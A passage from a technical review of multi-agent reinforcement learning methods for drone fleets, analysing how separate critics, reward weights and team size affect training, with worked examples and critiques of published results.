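| Goes first | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Waits | −0.5 | +1.5 | +1 |

With a single critic, drone A learns from the sum and starts to wait, which gives the fleet a reward of 9. With MCPO, A learns only from its own advantage and starts to go first, which gives the fleet a reward of 7. B's advantage of +1.5 reinforces whatever B was doing while A waited. Both critics are perfectly accurate, and their predictions contain all the information the actor needs to learn to wait. MCPO loses this information because it never applies B's advantage to A's action.

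The shared actor therefore learns to choose actions for each drone that increase that drone's own return, as in MADDPG. It receives every drone's position, but its training doesn't reward a drone for giving way when doing so lowers that drone's own return. This matters less in Alon and Zhou's task, where a collision ends the episode for every drone. Partial reward decoupling would avoid the problem by keeping the other drone's reward in the update for the drone that gives way.

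Some details of MCPO are also unclear. The formula for repeating the advantages gives the list's length but not its order. For two drones with four rotors each, the list could contain A¹ four times and then A² four times, or it could alternate between A¹ and A². Alternating would train half of each drone's rotors on the other drone's advantage, so Alon and Zhou's aim of tracing each error to its source requires the first order. A figure caption also mentions a "recurrent parent network" that balances the critics' estimates, but neither the equations nor the published algorithm includes one. If the experiments used such a network, it may have contributed to the results.

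Alon and Zhou's comparison with a single critic therefore can't show which part of MCPO caused the difference. Besides making separate predictions, MCPO and the multi-head version route the advantages and clip each output separately. A better test would train one critic per drone, add all their advantages, and apply the sum to every drone. If that system did no better than a single critic, more accurate predictions couldn't explain MCPO's results.

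### Hidden weights

Separate critics may seem to make reward weights unnecessary. The bodyguards that Sheikh and Bölöni trained with MADDPG learned from

αr_team + (1 − α)r_individual

The researchers object that finding a good α takes time and that some situations call for more emphasis on security than others, so they count removing α as a benefit of DE-MADDPG.

DE-MADDPG adds the team and individual gradients, giving each a weight of one. With exact critics, the sum is the gradient of r_team + r_individual, which points in the same direction as the gradient of the original formula with α = 0.5. DE-MADDPG therefore still depends on a choice of weights, and a designer who wants more emphasis on security has to change them.

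Equal weights were reasonable for the bodyguards because both rewards range from −1 to 0 per step. If the penalty for standing at the wrong distance were −10 instead of −1, its gradient would be ten times as large. That would be equivalent to setting α to about 0.09 in the original formula.

MCPO also has hidden weights. If one drone's rewards were ten times as large as the others', its advantages would also be ten times as large, and it would have ten times as much influence on the parameters that all the drones share. Routing keeps its advantages away from the other drones' outputs, but they still affect the shared layers that produce those outputs. This imbalance wouldn't show up in Alon and Zhou's main task, where every drone has the same job.

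Separate critics make reward weights easier to change. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the critic predicts each reward's unweighted return, and the algorithm applies the weights (1 by default) afterwards. If the designer changes a weight during training, the existing predictions remain correct for the current policy, whereas a single critic would have to learn the new weighted total.

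### Different weights for different agents

*Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the weights explicit and lets each agent have its own. Its example is two self-driving cars at a crossing without traffic lights. If both put speed first, they may crash, and if both put safety first, they may both wait. They do better if one favours speed and the other safety.

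Their method is called Preference Coordinated Multi-agent Policy Optimization (PCMA). Each agent i has a preference pᵢ, a list of weights for its objectives that adds up to one. At each step, a network called a planner uses the agent's observation to produce a probability distribution over such lists, and the agent draws one from it. The actor then chooses an action based on both the observation and the preference. The agent's advantage is

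Aᵢ = A_team + λ pᵢ · Aᵢ_ind

where Aᵢ_ind lists the agent's advantages for its separate objectives and λ sets their overall influence. The planner itself learns from the team's advantage, with an added incentive for agents to have different preferences.

Suppose that, for both cars, waiting has an advantage of −1 for speed and +1 for safety. A car with weights of 0.2 for speed and 0.8 for safety gets −0.2 + 0.8 = +0.6 for waiting. A car with the opposite weights gets −0.6. These values favour waiting for the first car and driving on for the second, even though their critics made identical predictions. If both cars weighted the objectives equally, both would get zero, and neither would have a reason from these rewards to go first. PCMA also includes the team advantage in every agent's update, so an agent can learn to yield if yielding increases the team reward.

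With fixed preferences, one critic per agent could learn the weighted total, because expected returns add. PCMA needs separate predictions because preferences change from step to step.

Wang and colleagues prove that differences in preference can help the team, but their proof assumes that agents differ in the right direction. Let pᵢ be the weights agent i places on its objectives, and let bᵢ be the vector of how much a small update for each objective would improve the team's return. The preferences then contribute Σᵢ pᵢ · bᵢ to that improvement. Suppose b is (0, 2) for the first agent and (2, 0) for the second. If both agents weight their objectives equally, the contribution is 2. If each puts all its weight on its useful objective, the contribution rises to 4, but if each puts all its weight on the other objective, it falls to 0. The agents' preferences differ equally in the last two cases,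 so diversity alone does not help the team.

The learned preferences seemed to help in practice. In one task, two agents had to cover two landmarks, and each agent had a separate objective for getting close to each landmark. The agents learned to prefer different landmarks and succeeded every time, compared with 80% of the time for agents trained with MAPPO on equally weighted objectives. In a drone task called Catch, the success rate was 94% with PCMA, 87% with MADDPG and 53% with MAPPO. The differences were much smaller in three StarCraft battles, where PCMA tied with MAPPO in one and beat it by 3 and 7 percentage points in the others. All these results come from only three random seeds.

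The researchers also compared the learned preferences with random ones and with a version in which all agents used the average preference. They conclude that the learned preferences coordinate the agents and don't merely add variety. In the landmark task, training was stable with λ at 0.1 or 0.2 but became unstable at 0.5, so individual rewards can still interfere with the team reward even when each reward has its own critic.

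### Credit for several objectives

A designer can also postpone choosing the weights. *Towards Multiagent Coordination under Multiple Objectives and Sparse Rewards* (Thakar, 2026) describes D_MO, a credit assignment method that works with a set of joint policies, each with a different trade-off between the objectives. D_MO measures the quality of the set by its hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area of all the results that at least one policy matches or beats, measured from a chosen reference point. An agent's credit is the amount by which the hypervolume falls when a default behaviour replaces that agent's behaviour in one policy.

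Suppose two policies earn (3, 1) and (1, 3) on two objectives. Together they cover an area of 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, measured from (0, 0) and counting the overlap only once. If replacing one agent's behaviour lowers the first result to (1, 1), the area falls to 3, so the agent's credit is 2.

Basing credit on area avoids the problem of units, because multiplying one objective by ten would multiply every area by ten and wouldn't change which agent gets the most credit. In a simulated exploration task with rovers and rare rewards, D_MO improved performance by up to 20%. But training produces a set of policies, and someone still has to choose which one to use.

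Thakar also describes MAPEX, a single-agent method that starts from policies already trained on one objective each. It combines their critics' advantages in a sum with explicit weights, then trains a new policy to imitate the recorded actions with the highest combined advantages. The sum is only a guide, not the exact advantage of any one policy, because each critic learned the returns of a different policy.

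### One actor in many environments

A finding in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) may seem to contradict the additivity result. The paper studies one actor that learns the same task in several environments, such as different levels of a game. Such setups usually use a single critic for all the environments. The actor often learned much better when the critic's estimates, but not the actor's actions, could depend on which environment each recording came from.

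In the smallest example, two environments look the same at first. In the easy one, the right action earns 1 and the wrong action earns 0.9. In the hard one, the right action earns 0.2 and the wrong action earns nothing. As the actor improves, a critic that can't tell the environments apart comes to predict about 0.6. The update then reinforces the wrong action in the easy environment, which has an advantage of +0.3, and discourages the right action in the hard one, which has an advantage of −0.4.

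These errors cancel in the average update. Liu and colleagues prove for a simple model that both kinds of critic eventually lead the actor to the best action. With a critic that takes the environment into account, every update after some point makes that action more likely, but with a shared critic, if the action's reward differs between environments, some updates keep making it less likely.

They then trained a simulated two-legged robot on 100 terrains and tested it on 100 new ones. Its average return was 90.7 with a shared critic and 190.4 with a critic that had a separate output for each terrain. Making the shared critic about five times as large didn't close the gap. Across 16 video games, separate outputs raised the average score on new levels by 40.8%. The gain was 33.3% when the researchers also normalised the critic's targets with PopArt, so differences in scale don't seem to explain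 the gain.

A further experiment, in which the agent balanced a pole, showed that the critic needed information about the environment. Separate outputs helped when gravity differed between two levels but made no clear difference when gravity was the same. There was also no benefit when the researchers used the same output for both levels.

Liu and colleagues' actor is in one environment at a time, and the shared critic predicts an average because it has no information about which one. A drone fleet with several rewards can receive all of them at every step, and a critic with access to the full state predicts their sum. That critic isn't missing any information, so exact single and separate critics still agree. The gains from telling environments apart therefore aren't evidence that a fleet needs a critic for each reward. They are more relevant to the game characters that Mysore et al. trained,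 which follow one style at a time. A single critic for those characters has to learn to distinguish the styles, and its predictions may mix them until it does.

The analysis also helps explain why routing can speed up learning. If two drones don't affect each other, the second drone's advantage adds an unrelated offset to the first drone's. An action worth −0.5 to the first drone gets a total of +1 if the second happens to gain 1.5, so the update reinforces a mistake. These offsets can slow learning without changing its average direction. However, the theory assumes that the same action is best in every environment, so it doesn't cover drones at a narrow gap, where the best action for one drone isn't the best for the fleet.

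Liu and colleagues also tried a completely separate critic network for each terrain, but the robot learned much more slowly than with a critic that had shared layers and separate outputs. Alon and Zhou, by contrast, found that separate networks generally did better than separate outputs. The amount of data may explain the difference, since each terrain's network could learn only from attempts on that terrain, while each of MCPO's critics can learn from every step of its drone's flight.

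## Whether agents stay coordinated as their number grows

Alon and Zhou developed MCPO mainly for larger fleets. They found that a single critic could slowly train two or three drones but failed with more. They conclude that separate critics let one actor coordinate "a higher number of agents". Their measurements partly support this conclusion. Separate critics clearly led in fleets of four to six drones, but every design lost most of its reward as the fleet grew.

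### Why larger teams are harder to train

When agents share a reward, each agent's gradient contains noise from whatever the other agents happened to do. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, approximate the variance of agent i's gradient estimate as

Var(gᵢ) ≈ σ²_self + (N − 1)σ²_others

where N is the number of agents. The first term comes from the agent's own random choice of actions and the second from everyone else's. If all agents contribute equally, a team of ten has ten times the variance of a single agent, and training needs ten times as many recorded flights for an equally reliable gradient. Avalon-M1 trained teams of up to nine without individual credit by averaging over thousands of attempts per update.

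Yang and Liu measured the effect in a small game where each of N agents places one unit of demand on one of N resources, and all of them share the penalty for congestion. They could calculate the exact gradient and compare the estimates with it. The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. It grew 640-fold while the number of agents grew 300-fold, somewhat faster than the formula predicts.

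The formula follows an analysis by Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*. They compared a central critic, which scores the actions of all agents together, with a local critic, which scores only the agent's own action. They proved that, if both critics are exact, the central one gives noisier gradients, and the extra noise grows on the order of the number of agents. COMA's baseline reduces the noise from other agents but leaves the noise from the agent's own exploration.

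Lowe and colleagues had argued the opposite for MADDPG, that a central critic reduces variance because the other agents' actions are no longer unexplained randomness. The two arguments are compatible. An exact local critic averages over the other agents' possible actions, but a real one must learn that average from noisy returns while those agents keep changing. A central critic is easier to train, but its scores vary more from one recorded step to the next.

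Rewards that depend on joint success can also make learning harder as the team grows. Lowe and colleagues analysed N agents that each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability and earn a reward only if all of them choose 1. A single attempt moves the policy in the right direction with probability 0.5^N, which is one in four for two agents and one in 16,384 for fourteen. All other attempts earn nothing and leave the policy unchanged. Low variance in the gradient does not show that a large team is learning. In this example the variance falls as agents are added because almost every estimate is zero, but the average gradient falls faster than the standard deviation. The ratio of average to standard deviation is 0.58 for two agents and 0.008 for fourteen.

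The networks also grow with the number of agents. Lowe and colleagues suggest keeping the critics' inputs small by including only an agent's neighbours. MCPO's actor also has to control more motors at once, with 8 outputs for two drones and 56 for fourteen.

Finally, a larger fleet has more pairs of drones that could collide. N drones form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 1 pair for two drones, 15 for six and 91 for fourteen. If each pair had a 1% chance of colliding in an episode, independently of the others, two drones would avoid a collision in 99% of episodes and fourteen drones in only 40%.

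Lowe and colleagues trained agents to spread out over several landmarks. With MADDPG, which uses central critics, teams of three agents had 0.21 collisions per episode and teams of six had 1.37. With local critics, they had 0.38 and 1.59. Central critics cut collisions by 44% in the smaller team but by only 14% in the larger one, although these figures come from only three random seeds.

MCPO avoids some of the noise because each drone learns only from its own advantage. If the drones didn't affect each other, the second term in Yang and Liu's formula would disappear for MCPO but keep growing for a single critic. On this reasoning, MCPO's lead should widen as the fleet grows.

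### MCPO with 2 to 14 drones

Alon and Zhou generally trained each design eight times for each fleet size, with 150,000 episodes per run. The table shows the mean reward.

| Drones | Separate critics | Multi-head critic | Single critic | Lead of separate critics over single critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.58 | 66.73 | 65.07 | 5% |
| 3 | 59.08 | 62.46 | 56.64 | 4% |
| 4 | 57.08 | 51.76 | 46.71 | 22% |
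| 5 | 49.14 | 45.09 | 41.38 | 19% |
| 6 | 43.51 | 37.04 | 33.74 | 29% |
| 7 | 31.23 | 32.43 | 29.33 | 6% |
| 10 | 22.34 | 22.16 | 19.45 | 15% |
| 14 | 13.43 | 12.72 | 12.14 | 11% |

Separate critics beat the single critic at every team size, by 8 to 10 points with four to six drones but by only 1.3 points with fourteen. The multi-head critic did best with three and seven drones, and with ten it nearly matched separate critics.

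Some of these differences may be due to chance. If the reported standard deviations describe the spread between the eight runs, separate critics' lead over the single critic is within the noise for two and three drones and outside it for larger fleets. The multi-head critic's two wins over separate critics are also within the noise, and separate critics clearly beat it only with four and six drones.

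In the table, the reward varies much more with the number of drones than with the design. Between two drones and fourteen, it fell by 80% with separate critics and by 81% with each of the other designs. If Alon and Zhou's "aggregated reward" is the sum over all drones, as the name suggests, the reward per drone fell from about 34 to just under 1.

They write that the performance gap becomes apparent with more agents, which is true up to six drones, and that training with a single critic breaks down with more than three or four. If so, fourteen drones with separate critics earned only 11% more than drones whose training had failed. A score for untrained drones would show how much any of the fleets of fourteen had learned.

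The larger fleets also trained less. Every fleet flew the same number of episodes, but the program updates its networks only after recording a fixed number of steps, and a collision ends an episode early. With separate critics, two drones received about 7,960 updates on average and fourteen received about 1,210. The hardest task therefore got about 15% as much training as the easiest, and longer training might have improved the results for large fleets.

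The seven-drone results look odd for the same reason. Separate critics had only about 1,750 updates, fewer than with ten drones, while the multi-head critic had about 3,280. Either the drones with separate critics crashed unusually early or some of the runs stopped before the end. Either would help explain why the lead over a single critic drops suddenly from 29% to 6%.

### Similar rewards and longer flights

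Alon and Zhou's second measure is the similarity of the drones' average rewards r̄₁, …, r̄ₙ, the cosine measure that equals 1 when all the rewards are equal:

S = (r̄₁ + … + r̄ₙ) / (√n √(r̄₁² + … + r̄ₙ²))

(Their formula also contains an absolute value, but it doesn't change the result, because a cosine is never more than 1.)

Drones that all earn the same positive average reward get a perfect score of 1, even if they all perform badly. Two drones that earn 1 each score the same as two that earn 10 each. If one earns 8 and the other 4, the score is 0.95, although both do far better than the pair that earns 1 each.

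The score can also be high when the drones' rewards differ widely. If four drones in a fleet of six earn the same reward and two earn nothing, the score is still 0.82. In general, S equals 1/√(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the drones' rewards divided by their mean, so a score of 0.82 means that the standard deviation is about 70% of the mean.

With two drones, the similarity of rewards was 0.925 for separate critics, 0.898 for the multi-head critic and 0.893 for the single critic. With four drones, separate critics led the single critic by 0.864 to 0.824. With fourteen, separate critics scored 0.819, the multi-head critic 0.817 and the single critic 0.816. Alon and Zhou describe the similarity as high and cite it as evidence of effective training, but in large fleets it barely distinguishes their method from the one they say fails.

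As the fleet grew from ten to fourteen drones, the similarity rose very slightly for every design, while the reward fell by about 40%. So the measure can improve while performance gets much worse. It is better suited to detecting whether a fleet neglects some of its drones, provided someone also checks how well the others are doing.

Episode length is a better measure of coordination in this task, because a collision ends the episode. Alon and Zhou report that episodes with a single critic became relatively shorter as the fleet grew, and that separate critics did better than the multi-head critic. But the number of updates is proportional to the average episode length over all of training, if each update uses the same number of steps. By that measure, the multi-head critic had the longest episodes in every fleet of two to seven drones. Both findings could be correct if separate critics caught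 up late in training.

On the same measure, episodes with fourteen drones were 85% to 88% shorter than episodes with two. Drones that crash early have less time to collect rewards, so collisions may account for much of the fall in reward.

Episode length is also a flawed measure, because drones that hover safely without ever reaching their targets can have long episodes. Reporting arrivals and collisions separately, as Su and Aouf do, is clearer. In one of their mazes, both drones reached their goals in 80% of test flights, but 40% of flights included a collision. These add up to 120%, so at least 20% of flights counted as successes despite a collision, which a success rate alone would not show.

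Su and Aouf write that their system scales to any number of drones, but they tested it with only two. In a maze the drones had not trained in, both arrived in 75% of 20 flights. If each drone's success were independent and equally likely, all the drones in a fleet of fourteen would arrive in only about 13% of flights, even without extra crowding.

### Critics at several levels

MCPO has difficulty with larger fleets, possibly because no drone learns from the effect of its actions on the others' rewards. Eckel and Meeß's Hierarchical Lead Critic (HLC), introduced in February 2026, accounts for these effects by updating each actor with its local critic and then with critics for larger groups.

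Training updates the agents in random order, and each update takes into account the changes already made to the other agents. If the local critic's update moves a drone too far left for the formation, the group critic's update can take the new action into account and move the drone back. The group critic's update always comes last, so the final adjustment favours cooperation.

Eckel and Meeß tested HLC with three, five and eight drones that escort a moving target. Each drone loses reward when it is far from the target, and also when the centre of the fleet is. A drone's formation reward is highest when its nearest neighbours, up to three of them, are all at a distance of 1. In a fourth task, Surveillance4, four drones must spread out around a target while staying level with each other and 4 units above it. In the last task, the standard SimpleSpread, agents must cover several landmarks without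 colliding.

The experiments compared HLC with two systems based on soft actor-critic. HASAC has only a central critic, which learns from the team reward, and ISAC has only local critics, which learn from individual rewards. Each system ran with five random seeds on each task.

HLC learned faster than HASAC, which uses only a central critic, and ISAC, which uses only local critics. It also ended with higher rewards than either in all three escort tasks and in Surveillance4. ISAC did better than HASAC in most of these tasks because a drone has to learn to follow the target before its place in the formation matters. In SimpleSpread, where most of the reward is shared, ISAC did worse than HASAC, and HLC performed about as well as HASAC. HLC's main strength seems to be that a designer doesn't have to know in advance which kind of reward will matter more.

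It also stayed ahead with eight drones when each drone could observe only its two or four closest neighbours. This is encouraging for larger fleets, where a drone could not track all the others. But eight is a small fleet, and every drone had its own actor and critics. Eckel and Meeß acknowledge that the successive updates lengthen training and suggest sharing parameters between agents to shorten it.

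HLC differed from HASAC and ISAC in more than its critics. Its more elaborate actor can't explain its whole lead, because HLC also won when it used the same plain actor as the other two. In the escort tasks, HLC updated its group critic four times and its local critics twice for every update of the other systems' critics. But when Eckel and Meeß gave HASAC and ISAC more updates in the eight-drone task, both got worse. Extra training is therefore an unlikely explanation for HLC's lead, although testing HLC with fewer updates would show how much it depends on them.

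Averaging the two critics' gradients instead of applying them in turn slowed HLC's learning and, in Surveillance4, also clearly lowered its final reward. The averaged version still beat HASAC and ISAC, so having both kinds of critic seems to matter more than applying their gradients in turn.

Eckel and Meeß attribute the difference to conflicting gradients. Another explanation is that two successive updates can move the actor about twice as far as a single averaged one. Testing averaging with a higher learning rate, or with twice as many updates, would help distinguish the two explanations.

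### When crashing looks cheap to the team

The escort task also shows how a team reward can become misleading as a team grows. When the crash penalty was 320, eight drones trained with HASAC learned to crash immediately, because ending the episode that way reduced the team reward by only 40 per drone.

The same calculation applies to other team sizes. If a team of N drones receives a total penalty of P for a crash, then, ignoring discounting, its total reward is higher after an immediate crash than after a full flight whenever the drones would lose more than P/N each during the flight. Each drone can lose up to 200 over a full flight of 200 steps, so untrained drones can easily lose more than P/N.

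Eckel and Meeß normally use a crash penalty of 200 for three drones and 500 for eight, or about 67 and 63 per drone. With sixteen drones, a penalty of 500 would be about 31 per drone. A designer who trains on the team total therefore has to raise the penalty roughly in proportion to the size of the fleet. A local critic doesn't need this adjustment, because a drone loses 320 by crashing and at most 200 by flying on.

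A higher penalty doesn't necessarily produce good teamwork. With eight drones and the usual penalty of 500, HASAC mostly learned to avoid ending the episode and still escorted the target poorly.

The sign of the rewards also matters. Alon and Zhou's drones earned positive rewards on average, so a crash deprived the whole fleet of future reward. In the escort task, a crash spares the other seven drones their future penalties. Designers could remove this incentive to crash by adding a constant to every step's reward so that continuing to fly always earns a positive reward, but drones might then prolong an episode instead of finishing a task.

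### Learning with hundreds of agents

Yang and Liu deal with the noise in a different way. Their method, Descent-Guided Policy Gradient (DG-PG), is for systems such as data centres and power grids, where engineers already have a mathematical model of what efficient operation looks like. The model describes a good overall state but not what each agent should do. DG-PG changes agent i's advantage to

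(1 − α)Aᵢ − α(x − x̃)·zᵢ

where x is the state that the agents' actions produced, x̃ is the state that the model recommends, and zᵢ is the effect of agent i's action on x. The weight α determines how much the agents learn from the model.

Suppose every server in a data centre should have a load of 10. If an agent sends a job of size 1 to a server whose load rises to 15 as a result, the second part of the formula lowers the agent's advantage by 5α. If the server's load rises only to 7, the agent's advantage goes up by 3α. This adjustment depends on the server the agent chose and not on the jobs sent elsewhere, so more agents add little noise. In the congestion game, the variance of the second part levelled off at about 2 from 100 agents onwards.

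Yang and Liu first tested DG-PG on scheduling jobs in a simulated data centre, comparing it with MAPPO, which has a central critic, and IPPO, which has local critics. With two agents, all three performed about equally well. With ten, DG-PG scored −9.7, MAPPO −29.4 and IPPO −28.7, even though MAPPO and IPPO trained for 2.5 times as many episodes. Using a central critic instead of local ones made almost no difference to performance with the larger team.

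DG-PG trained 1,500 agents in about 35 minutes on a laptop. With 200 or more agents, it slightly outperformed a central scheduler that used information about all the servers. It also did better than two standard controllers at adjusting the output of up to 1,500 power generators.

The paper's proof that the variance stops growing depends on choosing the best α for each team size, which approaches 1 as the team grows. The experiments with 100 or more agents used a fixed α of 0.9. This gives the noisy part of the gradient a weight of 0.1, which reduces its variance to a hundredth but doesn't stop it from growing with team size. With the figures from the congestion game, this part would still contribute a variance of about 57 for 1,500 agents.

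Large teams trained this way therefore learn mostly from the engineers' model and only slightly from the reward. This works if moving towards the recommended state reliably improves the result. Yang and Liu acknowledge that other systems would need a different source of guidance, so the method doesn't help a drone fleet unless someone can describe a good arrangement of the whole fleet in advance.

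### Teams that change size

A real fleet can also shrink during a mission, when a battery runs out or a motor fails. Alon and Zhou expected separate critics to help here, but they compared fleets that started at different sizes. De Souza Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026) tested this more directly in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting*. They trained drones to collect data from ground sensors by flying within 20 metres of each one.

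F-MADDPG uses one actor for all drones and one central critic, so the number of critics stays the same when the number of drones changes. Both learn from a single team reward. Each drone runs the actor on its own observation. An attention mechanism combines the information about however many sensors and teammates there are, and a mask marks the entries to ignore. When a drone fails, it disappears from the others' observations and from the critic's input, and the rest continue the mission.

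Training used teams of one to eight drones and up to 36 sensors. All drones share one actor, so a step with eight drones provides eight times as much experience as a step with one, and large teams could dominate what the actor learns. The researchers therefore chose each team size N with probability proportional to 1/N, so that 37% of episodes started with a single drone and about 5% with eight. Compared with choosing all sizes equally often, this raised the success rate by 3 percentage points on average and by 9.7 points for a single drone.

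With the resulting policy, the team still visited all the sensors in 99.7% of missions when each drone had a 0.2% chance of failing at every step. This was within 0.1 percentage points of the rate without failures. Policies trained with failures did no better.

A policy trained only with five drones did much worse as failures became more likely. The policy trained with varying team sizes kept a high success rate because it had already learned to handle a team of four, which is what remains when a team of five loses a drone.

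The policy also worked with more drones than it had trained with. Eight drones finished in 24.6 seconds on average, and twenty in 15.5 seconds. De Souza Lamenza and colleagues point out that each drone observed at most its seven closest teammates, so its observations had the same form in a team of twenty as in a team of eight. A version with ordinary networks, which filled the places of missing drones with a fixed number, also improved with larger teams.

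This growth is easier to handle than the growth MCPO was tested on. The reward doesn't penalize collisions, so extra drones share the work without making the task more dangerous. The experiment shows that one policy can divide a task among a changing number of drones, but it doesn't test whether twenty drones can avoid colliding.

Each result also comes from a single training run, so small differences between policies may be due to chance. One comparison avoids this problem by using the same trained policy throughout. When each drone could observe only its closest teammate instead of seven, teams of three finished in 47 seconds on average instead of 84.5. In teams of nine or more, the restriction slowed the drones by about a second.
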